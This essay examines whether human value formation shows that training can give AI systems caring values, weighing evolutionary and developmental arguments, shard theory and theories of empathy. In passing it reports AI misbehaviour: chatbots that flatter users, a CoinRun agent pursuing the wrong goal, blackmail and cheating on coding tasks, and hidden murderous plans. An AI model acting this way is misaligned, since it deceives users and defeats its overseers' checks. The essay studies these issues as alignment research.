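# Humans as evidence that trained minds can acquire robust and caring values

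## Two arguments from the same species

In debates about artificial intelligence, pessimists and optimists both cite human beings as evidence on one question: can training give a mind values that its makers would welcome? The question belongs to the study of alignment. In the strict sense, an AI system is aligned if it has the goals and values its makers intend; in a looser sense, if its goals and values are at least compatible with human welfare. Pessimists look at how the species came about. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and the creatures it produced care about a great many other things. Optimists look at how each person grows up. A child's brain learns under signals of reward and displeasure, and most children become adults who care about other people. (Some also care about animals, which can do very little for them in return.)

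### The evolution argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the pessimists' case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, starts with squirrels. A squirrel buries nuts without knowing that this helps spread its genes, and perhaps without knowing that it will provide food in winter. Its ancestors with a slight urge to hide food survived more winters, so the urge spread. A squirrel that hoarded because it wanted descendants would need concepts of winter, food and mating, but squirrels had to survive winter long before their brains could hold such concepts.

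Human tastes have the same sort of history, on this account. Natural selection could far more easily stumble on genes that tied the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure circuit than on genes that built in a concept of nutrition. Sweetness went along with nutrition, and nutrition with surviving children, so a liking for sweetness worked as a proxy. Yudkowsky and Soares call passing on genes the "training target", and they count friendship, love and joy, as well as fine food, among the things people ended up wanting instead. (They add that this origin makes love no less precious.)

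A proxy does little harm while it still correlates with the target. Soares, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described the gap as small in the ancestral environment and large once people had invented Oreos and Doritos. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a purer example, sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value that people made to satisfy a taste that exists because sweet things used to carry energy. People kept such tastes even after they learned what the tastes were for. *IABIED Book Review* retells a fable from the book in which one alien predicts that evolved humans will care only about reproducing. Another predicts that they will like various things correlated with reproduction, and go on liking them once they understand the connection. Humans' use of contraception shows that the second alien is right.

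The argument extends to AI through gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks. It adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, the weights, towards whatever would have scored better. This strengthens any internal mechanism that raises the score, and quite different mechanisms may raise the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that flatter their users. Training often rewarded flattery, and the models acquired something like an urge to flatter, much as squirrels have an urge to hoard. The *IABIED Book Review* gives a clearer example from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in the game CoinRun, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

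Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". That goes well beyond what the human example can deliver alone. The evolution argument proper is that optimising for a target need not instil the target, since in humans it didn't. To get from there to "vanishingly unlikely" they also need their claims that good values occupy a tiny region of the possible ones and that current training methods aim badly. (Critics dispute even whether people failed evolution's test, as in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.)

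### The argument from human care

The optimists' argument has several versions, and some of its friends, such as the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, are mainly proposing that people study how human values form. Spelled out in premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. From birth on, a human brain learns partly under reward signals, which innate circuits issue.
2. The genome does not write a person's adult values into the brain directly. They grow out of this learning and the person's experience.
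3. Most people come to care about some others for those others' sake, and some people care about beings much weaker than themselves.
4. So learning under reward can produce a mind that cares about others.
5. Training an AI resembles the learning of a human brain in the respects that made care possible.
6. So training could produce an AI that cares about people.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that humans are often kind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, they call the human tendency to wince at someone else's pain a "glorious accident". They dispute premise 5, the resemblance. They guess that early primates learned to predict one another by using their own brains as templates, and that fellow feeling was a by-product. An AI starts out with no humanlike brain to use as a template.

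The two arguments also rest on different standards for judging people. A couple who use contraception for twenty years and then adopt a child have failed by the standard of gene propagation, but by the standard of care they have done about as well as anyone does. Both arguments can therefore be sound, and restating one does not refute the other. The argument from human care also uses "alignment" in the loose sense, meaning that a mind turns out good for those around it. This is a lower bar than having exactly the goal somebody chose for it.

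### Genes, rewards and values

Two processes on very different timescales underlie the disagreement. Evolution works on genomes over many generations. A genome builds a brain with a learning process and reward circuits, and that brain then learns from experience for decades. Pope stresses in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that natural selection never acted directly on anyone's values. He argues that once you know a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, facts about evolution add nothing to your prediction of what that person will value. According to George Ainslie (2024), the goals of behaviour have to rest on patterns of reward because natural selection is slow.

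On this picture, the evolution argument covers the whole route from reproductive success to human values, while the argument from human care covers only the last part, learning within a lifetime. It is less clear which of these AI training resembles. The *IABIED Book Review* notes that AI companies often train a reward function on people's stated preferences and then train the chatbot against that reward function, which again makes two levels.

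Reward here means a training signal. In reinforcement learning, behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely, a rule that the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from watching cats solve puzzles. The signal comes from the reward function, which is code in an AI and innate drives in a brain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a detailed version of this account by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum), which can do little at birth, and a steering subsystem (chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem), which is mostly hardwired and rewards such things as food, warmth, play and exploration. Reproduction itself would not work as a reward for young animals, because it comes too late to teach them anything.

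Learned values are what a mind comes to care about through its own learning, as distinct from the signals that trained it. Pope's example is someone who grew up with dogs and loved them. The rewards were moments of pleasure in that person's own brain, but the adult wants dogs to go on existing and not to suffer. Similarly, most people wouldn't press a button that would flood their reward circuits but also kill a member of their family, even though pressing it would maximise reward. Turner argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a learner and need not become what the learner wants. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Values can also shift without any new reward. De Font Reaulx, in slides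 from 2026, imagines a man who wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less.

The best evidence that brains do something like reinforcement learning comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. In temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, the error at time t is

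δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward that arrives, V is the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A positive error raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Schultz, Dayan and Montague found this pattern in macaques in 1997. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. The firing of these neurons did not change for a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested more directly whether dopamine neurons drive learning. An animal that already has one reliable cue for food normally learns nothing about a second cue added to it, but rats did learn about the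 second cue when experimenters stimulated their dopamine neurons.

The idea that the brain is a reinforcement learner is still a hypothesis, and its basic form is probably too simple. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that animals learn from free exploration without reward, and many dopamine neurons do not signal reward prediction errors. In 2013, experimenters saw dopamine rise steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, where the classical theory predicts no response. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) links dopamine to learning about events that carry no reward. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) propose a rival model because some predictions of temporal difference learning conflict with experiments.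 According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 overview, recent findings have complicated the classical theory without overturning it. Byrnes's two subsystems are less well established, since nobody has fully worked out the circuits he proposes for social instincts.

The argument from human care requires innate signals that guide learning, but it doesn't require dopamine activity to match a particular equation, so it can survive considerable revision to the account of dopamine. However, if much of what people care about comes from imitation or reasoning, an engineer who copied only the reward signals would not reproduce that care.

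### What an existence proof gives

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. Wilbur Wright gave a good one in a 1909 legal deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. When he and his brother took up the problem in 1899, human flight was a byword for the impossible. But insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, with "the most dissimilar body structures", were flying every day, so it seemed reasonable to suppose that a man might fly too. This gave the brothers a reason to begin, but not a way to build a wing. Wright recalled that eminent scientists and inventors had tried and given up, and that probably ninety per cent of the so-called science of flying was false.

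Both arguments from the human species have this form. One is that optimisation missed its own target in the case of humans, so missing is possible. The other is that humans learn to care, so learning to care is possible. Neither fact shows how likely the outcome is in a new case. Estimating that requires a reference class, the set of cases on which the estimate is based, and the two camps choose different ones. The human example is also weaker than Wright's examples in one respect. Bats and beetles have very little flying anatomy in common, which made it more plausible that flight depended on something a machine could share, whereas caring humans all have the same kind of brain.

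### Four claims, and four meanings of "robust"

Someone who says humans show that alignment is possible may be making any of four claims, which differ a lot in strength.

The weakest claim is that caring minds are possible, and one caring person is enough to show it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares write that getting AIs to want the right things doesn't seem theoretically impossible with decades of work and unlimited retries.

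A stronger claim is that care develops reliably in ordinary brains with ordinary upbringings. Toddlers who help strangers are evidence for this, and people who never develop care are exceptions. Pope treats the variety among human beings as a wealth of data, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a bad sign because an engineer wants the same result every time. They also suspect that concern for all human beings, of the kind behind the abolition of slavery, needed a particular religious history to spread. If so, brains do not reliably develop it by themselves.

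The claim that care is robust is stronger still, and "robust" has at least four senses. Care that is robust across people is present in nearly everyone. This is a stricter standard than reliability. A process that works in 95 brains out of 100 is reliable enough for a village, but worrying if you plan to build one very powerful mind. Care that is robust across situations persists when an authority orders someone to do harm, or when nobody else in a crowd is helping. Experiments on obedience and on bystanders test for this kind of robustness, and they are a main source of evidence for situationism, the view that circumstances explain moral behaviour better than broad character traits do. Studies that follow the same people through their lives test whether care is robust over years. A man can be a devoted father for forty years and still hurt a stranger when told to, so care can be robust over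 years but fragile across situations.

The remaining sense is robustness under changes in power, meaning that people still care about others once they no longer need anyone's goodwill. Parents have this sort of power over infants, unchecked rulers over their subjects, and humans over nearly every other animal. This sense probably matters most for AI, because the fear concerns systems far more capable than the people they are supposed to care for. The two arguments also conflict most directly here. In Soares's junk food story, desires looked fine until people gained new ways to satisfy them. Pope thinks that a dog lover who gained enormous power over the future would be very unlikely to erase dogs from it.

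The strongest claim is that the human result carries over to AI. The mechanism of sympathy in the brain bears on this claim, and so does the behaviour of language models, which first learn from human text to produce what a human would produce (imitative learning). In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes traces much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about alignment to one innate signal, which he calls Approval Reward. This signal makes it rewarding for a person when someone thinking about them is pleased, and unpleasant when that someone is displeased. He suggests that optimists expect future powerful AIs to have something like it and pessimists expect them not to. He presents the idea to pessimists as a possible way forward, and to optimists as a warning that human decency may depend on a component AI could lack. His *Notes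 on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to put such drives into an AI's source code.

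## The proposal to study how people come to have values

In July 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope published *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. They treat humans as an existence proof, but their proposal is fairly modest. They want alignment researchers to find out how people come to value things. Turner wrote the text and credited Pope with the habit behind it of asking how people manage any part of the alignment problem that looks hard.

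The main example is a simplified problem that alignment theorists had long discussed, how to specify an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so the problem avoids the complications of human ethics, but it is still very hard. The AI might learn better physics partway through and find that nothing in its new picture of matter quite matches what it used to count as diamond. Or it might tamper with its own sensors and count diamonds that aren't there. Theorists had suggested solutions for idealised agents that nobody could build, and Turner complained that they had no particular evidence these were good places to look. But some people do value diamonds. A jeweller who learns at forty that solid objects are mostly empty space still wants diamonds, and she wouldn't accept a drug that made her falsely believe she had them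 as a substitute, so something in her brain already does much of what the theorists were trying to specify.

Turner also imagines people as billions of "protein computers" that an alien trained and left behind. Many of them value things in the outside world, and some care about each other. Alignment researchers who came across such machines would presumably want to know how they worked. Turner complains that researchers, including his earlier self, had instead dismissed people as a pile of evolutionary hacks with little to teach them.

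People value things and brains are physical, so some process in the brain produces the valuing. The question of how that process works is guaranteed to have an answer, whereas there may be no right formal definition of a diamond-maximiser. One reader objected that researchers sometimes need a formalism to play with, even an arbitrary one, before they can see a problem clearly, which seems fair. Another thought that an agent that plans with a model of the world needs little more to value real objects. A supporter of the essay answered that nobody knows how to make such an agent fill the world with diamonds, even with unlimited computing power.

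The guarantee covers only the existence of a mechanism. The mechanism could still be very complicated, or out of reach of present neuroscience, or useless in anything but a human brain (which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect). Turner doesn't claim otherwise. He refuses to extrapolate from people to AI without knowing the mechanism, and he holds his critics to the same rule. When one of them argued that a powerful AI would neglect weaker beings because people often do, Turner replied that this was reasoning by analogy from a few selected observations. By the same rule, nobody may argue that an AI will be kind because people often are. The 2022 essay therefore needs only the weakest of the four claims that people make about the human case, that caring minds are possible, and one jeweller is enough for the diamond example.

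### Birds and bits

The critic's more general worry was that many researchers had already thought about why people treat each other decently, and had concluded that the reasons wouldn't carry over to AI. For instance, people have roughly similar amounts of power, and he thought someone who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood would probably not turn out well. Pope gave two replies.

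One analogy is to flight, where no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds up also work for machines that lift hundreds of tons. Similarly, the limits of human kindness don't establish how far the process that produces it could go. Pope argued that until researchers know exactly why some people come to care about animals, they can't rule out adapting that process to make AIs care about people.

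As a warning against ruling things out, this works. It is worth seeing what made flight scale, though. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Double the speed and you get four times the lift. Someone who knows this can work out how large and how fast a machine must be to carry a ton, and can also see that flapping is optional. Nobody has anything like this equation for care. Without it, a researcher can't tell which features of a human upbringing correspond to the wing and which to the feathers.

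Pope's other reply uses some arithmetic. Keeping the better half of a group counts as one bit of selection, so picking the single best out of n people takes log₂ n bits. For a thousand people that is

log₂ 1000 = ln 1000 / ln 2 ≈ 6.908 / 0.693 ≈ 9.97

or about ten halvings. The most caring person in a thousand is thus only about 10 bits of selection away from the ordinary run of people. Pope thinks this is a reason for optimism. If whatever produces care in people had no room left to grow, he argues, people would hardly differ in how much they care, and in fact they differ a great deal.

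That last step is doubtful. Human eyesight varies enormously too, from blindness to vision about twice as sharp as the clinical standard, yet the sharpest eyes are close to the limit set by the size of the pupil and the spacing of the receptor cells. Much of the variation consists of people who fall short of that limit for one reason or another, and the same could be true of care. A telescope does far better than any eye, but you would learn that from optics and not from measuring the eyesight of a thousand people. Extra bits also buy less and less. If care follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million takes twice as many bits and is only about 4.9 above it. (The arithmetic works in the other direction as well: the least caring person in a thousand is also about 10 bits away.)

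Pope wanted to understand the process well enough to strengthen it, rather than to breed a kind AI by selecting the top scorers. But anyone who tries to strengthen it will need to measure whether they are succeeding, and people can usually measure only behaviour. Suppose a score for kind behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 with actual care. Then the top scorer in a thousand is on average only about 1.6 standard deviations more caring than the mean, half of what the score suggests. That estimate also assumes that nobody is faking. If two people in the thousand want to win and can fake a perfect score, the winner is probably one of them. Scores from ordinary life have a further problem. Nearly everyone there has something to lose by being cruel, so choosing the top scorer in a thousand, which is about ten bits of selection, might select only weakly for care that is robust under changes in power.

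### Two accounts of the mechanism

In September 2022, Pope and Turner proposed a mechanism in *The shard theory of human values*. They assume that most of the cortex starts out more or less blank, and that the brain learns both from reward and by predicting what it will sense next. When a baby happens to drink some juice, the sugar triggers a reward, and whatever the brain was doing just before becomes more likely to happen again when juice is in view. A shard is a set of such learned tendencies that grew out of similar rewards and become active in similar situations. The juice shard is little more than a reflex at first, but as the child's picture of the world improves, the shard comes to include things like going to look for juice in the kitchen. On this theory, adult values are a large collection of shards with a great deal of planning built around them.

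In the comments on the earlier essay, Turner outlined what an explanation of kindness would need. It would name the reward circuits involved and the childhood experiences that trigger them, and show that by then the child already has concepts for the reward to attach to. He used letters as placeholders for the circuits and experiences, and admitted that he could fill in only parts of the story. Steven Byrnes, who is looking for the same kind of explanation, lists shard theory in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* among explanations of human decency that he finds "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying". His own approach is also unfinished. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the question of what code would give an AI good motives towards others as an unsolved problem.

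Shard theory is meant to explain why people with many different childhoods develop roughly the same values, so it depends on the claim that care develops reliably, not just that it can develop. The theory is harder to reconcile with the claim that care is robust across situations, because if particular circumstances activate a value, it may have no influence in other circumstances.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gave perhaps the plainest statement of the existence proof in 2023. He wrote that human values exist and guide what real people do, so it is possible for a generally intelligent agent to be aligned, to some degree, with some moral code. This argument requires only the weakest claim. He then offered a mechanism very different from the one in the juice story. He argued that values are mostly concepts that people pick up from language and culture,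 with only a loose connection to innate drives. A hungry person does what has led to food before. Once people are fed and safe, though, strong rewards become rare, and they fall back on asking what they should do. Their culture has taught them what usually follows the word "should". The brain's reward system then attaches to these concepts, partly because other people praise and blame, and people come to want to live up to them.

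If Millidge is right, a language model that learns from the same culture's writing should acquire much the same moral concepts. He considers this the easy part and is much less sure that existing training methods make a model pursue those concepts. The concepts would also have to hold up against attempts to satisfy them in name only, whether by a person or through the model's own search for high-scoring actions. He therefore argues for the strongest claim, that the human result carries over to AI, on the basis of shared data rather than shared rewards, though he describes much of the account as speculative and expects many details to be wrong. He explains propaganda by saying that ideas people often hear together take on each other's good or bad associations. This is awkward for optimists, because values formed that way can change a good deal over the years without anyone offering an argument.

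### From a research proposal to a forecast

The 2022 essay recommended a direction for research. From 2023 on, optimists increasingly used the human case to predict how AI would turn out, which required stronger premises.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the pessimists' favourite comparison, which is between human evolution and AI development. The sharp left turn is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains and its behaviour stops matching human values. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, the essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Pope starts from the inefficiency of evolution, which discards most of what animals learn. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a generation of 20 years. Then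 the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and the genome changes slightly. Culture lets humans pass on some of what they learn. Even if they pass on only one part in 10,000, culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes do, and Pope attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to this difference. Pope argues that AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each step they keep, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

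He treats human values in a similar way. Each baby starts learning afresh in the world it is born into, so nobody alive today was trained on the savannah, although pessimists tend to picture humans as trained there and deployed among supermarkets. Ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs on different data, and the difference between them can't show how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change. This seems right, and it implies that better evidence would come from people whose circumstances change a lot after their values have formed, such as conscripts or new heads of state, though that evidence might or might not favour the optimists.

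Pope concludes that once you understand why something happened in evolution, and see that the cause is missing from AI development, you have no reason to cite evolution. He compares citing it anyway to learning about car safety from a firm that used landmines as hubcaps. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from a reference class, since hardly any of them involve a mechanism that applies directly to AI. The standard also applies to Pope's own preferred comparison, learning within a lifetime, which he considers much more informative than evolution. To use that comparison in a forecast, he needs the strongest of the four claims, which by his standard means showing that the causes of human care are present in AI training. He and Turner had proposed looking for those causes the year before.

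Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, made the positive case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She observes that human reward circuits are easy to trick and crude enough to fit in the genome, yet they reliably give people empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. An anthropologist watching humans 100,000 years ago could have listed these tendencies and predicted that they would last. She argues that AI developers play the role of the reward system and have far more sophisticated signals to work with. Her argument depends on the reward system being reliable, but she claims this for "every human", and some people never develop empathy. Her list also includes revenge, so her evidence that simple rewards produce predictable motives doesn't show that those motives are good.

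Later that year, Belrose and Pope took up the theme together in *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain or adjust its connections, and have only example, reward and punishment to work with, yet most people absorb their culture's values and treat others reasonably well. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, so they should be able to do better. The argument doesn't require people to be robustly good, since Belrose and Pope acknowledge that many people are selfish when they can get away with it and blame this on the poor tools available to parents.

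Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, thinks children turn out kind mostly because of innate drives, not the tools their parents use. Parents can ruin a child through isolation, malnutrition or lead dust, but crediting them with producing kind adults strikes him as almost as absurd as crediting them with producing adults whose hearts have four chambers. He guesses that the part of those drives that matters for compassion would come to hundreds of lines of code, which nobody knows how to write. He adds that training an AI on people's ratings doesn't fill this gap, because ratings reflect adult preferences, which are a product of the drives and can differ greatly from them, as what makes an adult laugh differs from the circuit that makes a baby laugh.

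Better tools for upbringing are good news if upbringing produces most of human kindness. But if innate drives produce most of it, the success of ordinary parents is little evidence about a system that lacks those drives, however closely its makers can inspect it. Inspection is also limited, since *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* points to a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on in it. Belrose and Pope answer that gradient descent doesn't require this understanding. It would find a secret plan to kill people and weaken it, because such a plan takes up circuitry without improving performance. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years, never act on it, and still have it after millions of other thoughts. He grants that many of Belrose and Pope's claims look plausible for AIs trained the way language models are, but he objects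 to applying them to AIs that learn as brains do.

The founders of the company Mechanize brought the comparison back in November 2025, in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue, much as Pope does, that gradient descent resembles learning in a brain more than it resembles evolution, because both work directly on the connections that determine behaviour. They then give an example. Raise a child in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and you can predict with high reliability that the child will grow up to consider it immoral too. You do get what you train for, they conclude. (Turner's description of human values as failures to match reward is hard to square with this.)

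Unlike most of the earlier versions, this example concerns alignment in the strict sense, with whatever values the teachers intend, so it has nothing to do with care. By the same reasoning, a child raised where everyone approves of slavery will probably approve of slavery. The example therefore requires that cultures reliably pass on whatever values they hold, and that AI training works similarly. It also assumes a culture whose members agree on their values, and few AI developers have training data that consistent. Even when people are taught that something is wrong, they may still do it. Medieval Christians learned that usury was a sin, but their merchants and bankers became very good at writing contracts that paid interest under another name.

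Barnett and colleagues also examine the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien drives, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. They find all of it recognisably human, and rare. One reader of the essay replied that this is little comfort, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, just from having preferences that other people don't share. To answer that objection, Barnett and colleagues would need to show that an AI's care for people stays robust when its power changes. They come closest when they observe that people keep giving AIs new tools and rarely catch them plotting to kill everyone, which is evidence about fairly small amounts of power.

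## How human brains may produce sympathy, and whether other minds would

When your brother shuts his hand in a car door, you feel awful even though no nerve runs from his hand to your brain. Belrose and Pope attribute much of human kindness to upbringing and Byrnes attributes it to innate drives, but either account has to explain this reaction. Innate circuits that make your own injuries hurt don't obviously respond to his. Millidge thinks sympathy arises from the way a brain like ours learns to predict reward, with almost no extra machinery. Byrnes thinks it requires special circuits, which an AI that learned as brains do would have only if somebody built them in. If Millidge is right, it is much easier to argue that AI training resembles human learning in the respects that matter for care.

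### Sympathy as a by-product

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that the brain needs a reward model, a learned function that predicts how rewarding a state of the world is. The cortex builds a very detailed model of the world, but the innate reward circuits output something closer to a single number, and no animal can try every situation to find out how rewarding it is. The reward model learns from situations the animal has experienced and estimates the reward of others, including those the animal only imagines while planning.

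The cortex can store one concept of a crushed finger, covering both yours and someone else's, more efficiently than two separate ones. Millidge estimates that a strictly self-centred model of the world would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. The brain's patterns for "my finger is crushed" and "his finger is crushed" therefore overlap a good deal, so a reward model that has learned to predict something bad from the first will also predict something bad from the second. Strictly speaking, the second prediction is a mistake, since nothing is about to happen to your own finger, and Millidge thinks empathy comes from this mistake.

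A toy example shows how it could happen. Suppose the reward model has only two inputs: p is 1 if somebody is in pain, and m is 1 if the pain is one's own. Its prediction is

V = w₁p + w₂m

If both weights start at zero and the model trains only on its own pain, where p = 1, m = 1 and the reward is −1, gradient descent changes both weights equally until each reaches −0.5. When the model then sees somebody else's pain, with p = 1 and m = 0, it predicts a reward of −0.5, half as bad as for its own pain.

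On this account, sympathy should increase with similarity. Millidge cites research in which people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to ours. Sympathy should also occur in all mammals. He reports that rats become more sensitive to pain after watching another rat get electric shocks, and that they won't pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat.

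Millidge distinguishes sympathy from understanding other minds. He expects any good enough predictor to learn such understanding, because what people think is so useful for predicting what they will do. A perfectly selfish planner could simulate your distress in detail and use the simulation to exploit you.

Millidge also thinks automatic sympathy is conditional. He describes a study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. Both groups showed an early empathic response to people on either side, but a moment later the response to the other side fell and the response to their own side rose. Millidge infers that the suppression is learned, since genes can't specify in advance who the enemy will be. So even if empathy arises almost automatically, it may not be robust across situations.

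### Why it might not last

Byrnes first objected in the comments on that essay that the mistake should correct itself. He expanded the objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, but an adult who loves tofu may still hate feta. You can also easily tell eating tofu yourself from watching your friend Ahmed eat it, since only the first fills your stomach. A reward model that kept predicting a treat when Ahmed ate would be wrong every time and would learn from those errors to stop.

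The toy model does this. It predicts −0.5 for someone else's pain, but the actual reward is 0, so the error pushes w₁ towards zero. If each such experience removes a tenth of what is left, w₁ is about −0.06 after twenty in a row. Further experience of its own pain moves the difference onto w₂. In the end w₁ is 0 and w₂ is −1, so the model predicts rewards with complete accuracy but is completely selfish, because only its own pain counts as bad.

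Byrnes concedes that there may be some spillover in early childhood, when a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also agrees that the concepts keep overlapping for life, and suspects that innate circuits use the overlap. But he denies that the overlap is enough to make anyone care.

Millidge had two answers. He thinks sympathy does partly wear off, since people who see a great deal of suffering often harden to it. Where it lasts, he suggests, some mechanism may respond to the empathic signal with real reward or displeasure, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This second answer weakens his claim considerably, because a brain with such a mechanism doesn't get its sympathy from learning alone. He can still make the more modest claim that learning easily provides a starting signal, which AI designers might build on too.

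Some reactions survive without being accurate. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take a punch to the stomach, which he attributes to false alarms doing little harm. Even if a flash in the corner of your eye comes before a blow only 2% of the time, you should tense up at every flash, because fifty cringes do less harm than one serious injury. The brain therefore gains little by correcting such errors quickly. But acting on sympathy can do a person great harm. People have endured torture for the sake of others, and a leftover flinch seems much too weak to explain that. One of Millidge's readers made a similar point about the rats, arguing that flinching at another rat's pain might escape correction but going without food should not. If so, the lever experiment supports an innate drive at least as well as it supports Millidge's explanation.

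Another reader argued that sympathy comes from simulating other people. They are important to us and hard to predict, and our own brains are very good models of theirs, so it makes sense to use them to think others' thoughts and feel some of what they feel. Byrnes agrees that we simulate others but not that this explains sympathy, since a torturer may be excellent at it. A commenter gave the milder example of coming from behind to win a strategy game, when he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay and grins.

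Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, suggested that people learn from experience that hurting others rarely benefits them, and then come to see it as morally wrong. Byrnes answered that wearing tight shoes rarely benefits people either, yet nobody thinks doing so is immoral, and people would wear them without guilt if they became useful. Barnett replied that people moralise the behaviour they are taught to see in moral terms, perhaps because a moral commitment makes others trust them. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the teaching takes hold, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive.

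Byrnes seems to have the better case on the narrow question. A mind that keeps learning should eventually notice if it gets nothing from other people's happiness. The argument is weaker for an AI whose developers freeze its weights after training, since any remaining spillover can no longer fade, though it would first have to survive training.

### One circuit and four kinds of reward

If sympathy needs its own innate signal, it is hard to explain how genes could link that signal to other people's feelings. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so no gene can specify which pattern of neural firing will come to mean that a friend is sad. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives Byrnes's hypothesis about how the brain solves this problem.

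Sympathy may begin with crude detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus for things like faces, voices and the way people walk. When one of these fires, it switches on a signal that roughly means "a person is here". Other circuits, mainly in and around the amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to accompany the signal and can then switch it on themselves, so thinking about an absent friend can also trigger it. Innate control over attention keeps this learning on track. If a spider runs past while you are daydreaming about a singer, your attention jumps to the spider, so you don't learn to fear the singer.

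The last step is the least certain. Byrnes suggests that when the "person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any sign of emotion in the cortex at that moment would then probably be about the other person, and the innate circuits could treat it that way. They would only need to detect sadness at the right moment, without having to interpret the thought "Ahmed is sad".

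This would also explain why sympathy doesn't fade. *Social drives 1* (2025), by Byrnes, gives another spider example. If only the sight of a spider triggered an unpleasant signal, you would soon learn to feel better by closing your eyes. A brain that issues the signal whenever you believe a spider is nearby would be safer. Likewise, believing that a friend is in pain produces real displeasure, so the reward model is correct when it predicts displeasure. If someone else's pain brings a reward of −0.3 instead of 0 in the toy model, the weights settle at −0.3 and −0.7, and further experience doesn't return the first weight to 0.

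Byrnes divides the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward. They depend on whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend, or someone you admire** | Sympathy Reward: your sister's toothache stops, and you feel relieved | Approval Reward: you realise that your boss's puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment |
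| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: the woman who stole your kettle burns her fingers on it | Provocation Reward: you needle a rival in a meeting and enjoy watching him go red |

Sympathy Reward makes you want your friends to be happy, and Approval Reward makes you want them to think well of you. With enemies, both rewards reverse, so you enjoy their suffering and enjoy annoying them. You can see the same person as a friend at one time and an enemy at another. If Byrnes is right about this switch, compassion and spite use much the same brain mechanisms, and anyone who cites human care as evidence has to accept that the same brain also produces cruelty.

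In Byrnes's account, morality comes mostly from Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he guesses that it fires thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is around. For example, someone saving up for a car gives up small pleasures now for a reward months away, which is hard to explain if only the car is rewarding. Byrnes thinks the saver is also rewarded throughout by pride, which comes from imagining that friends would approve of the decision to save.

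### Why the robot only wants to be seen

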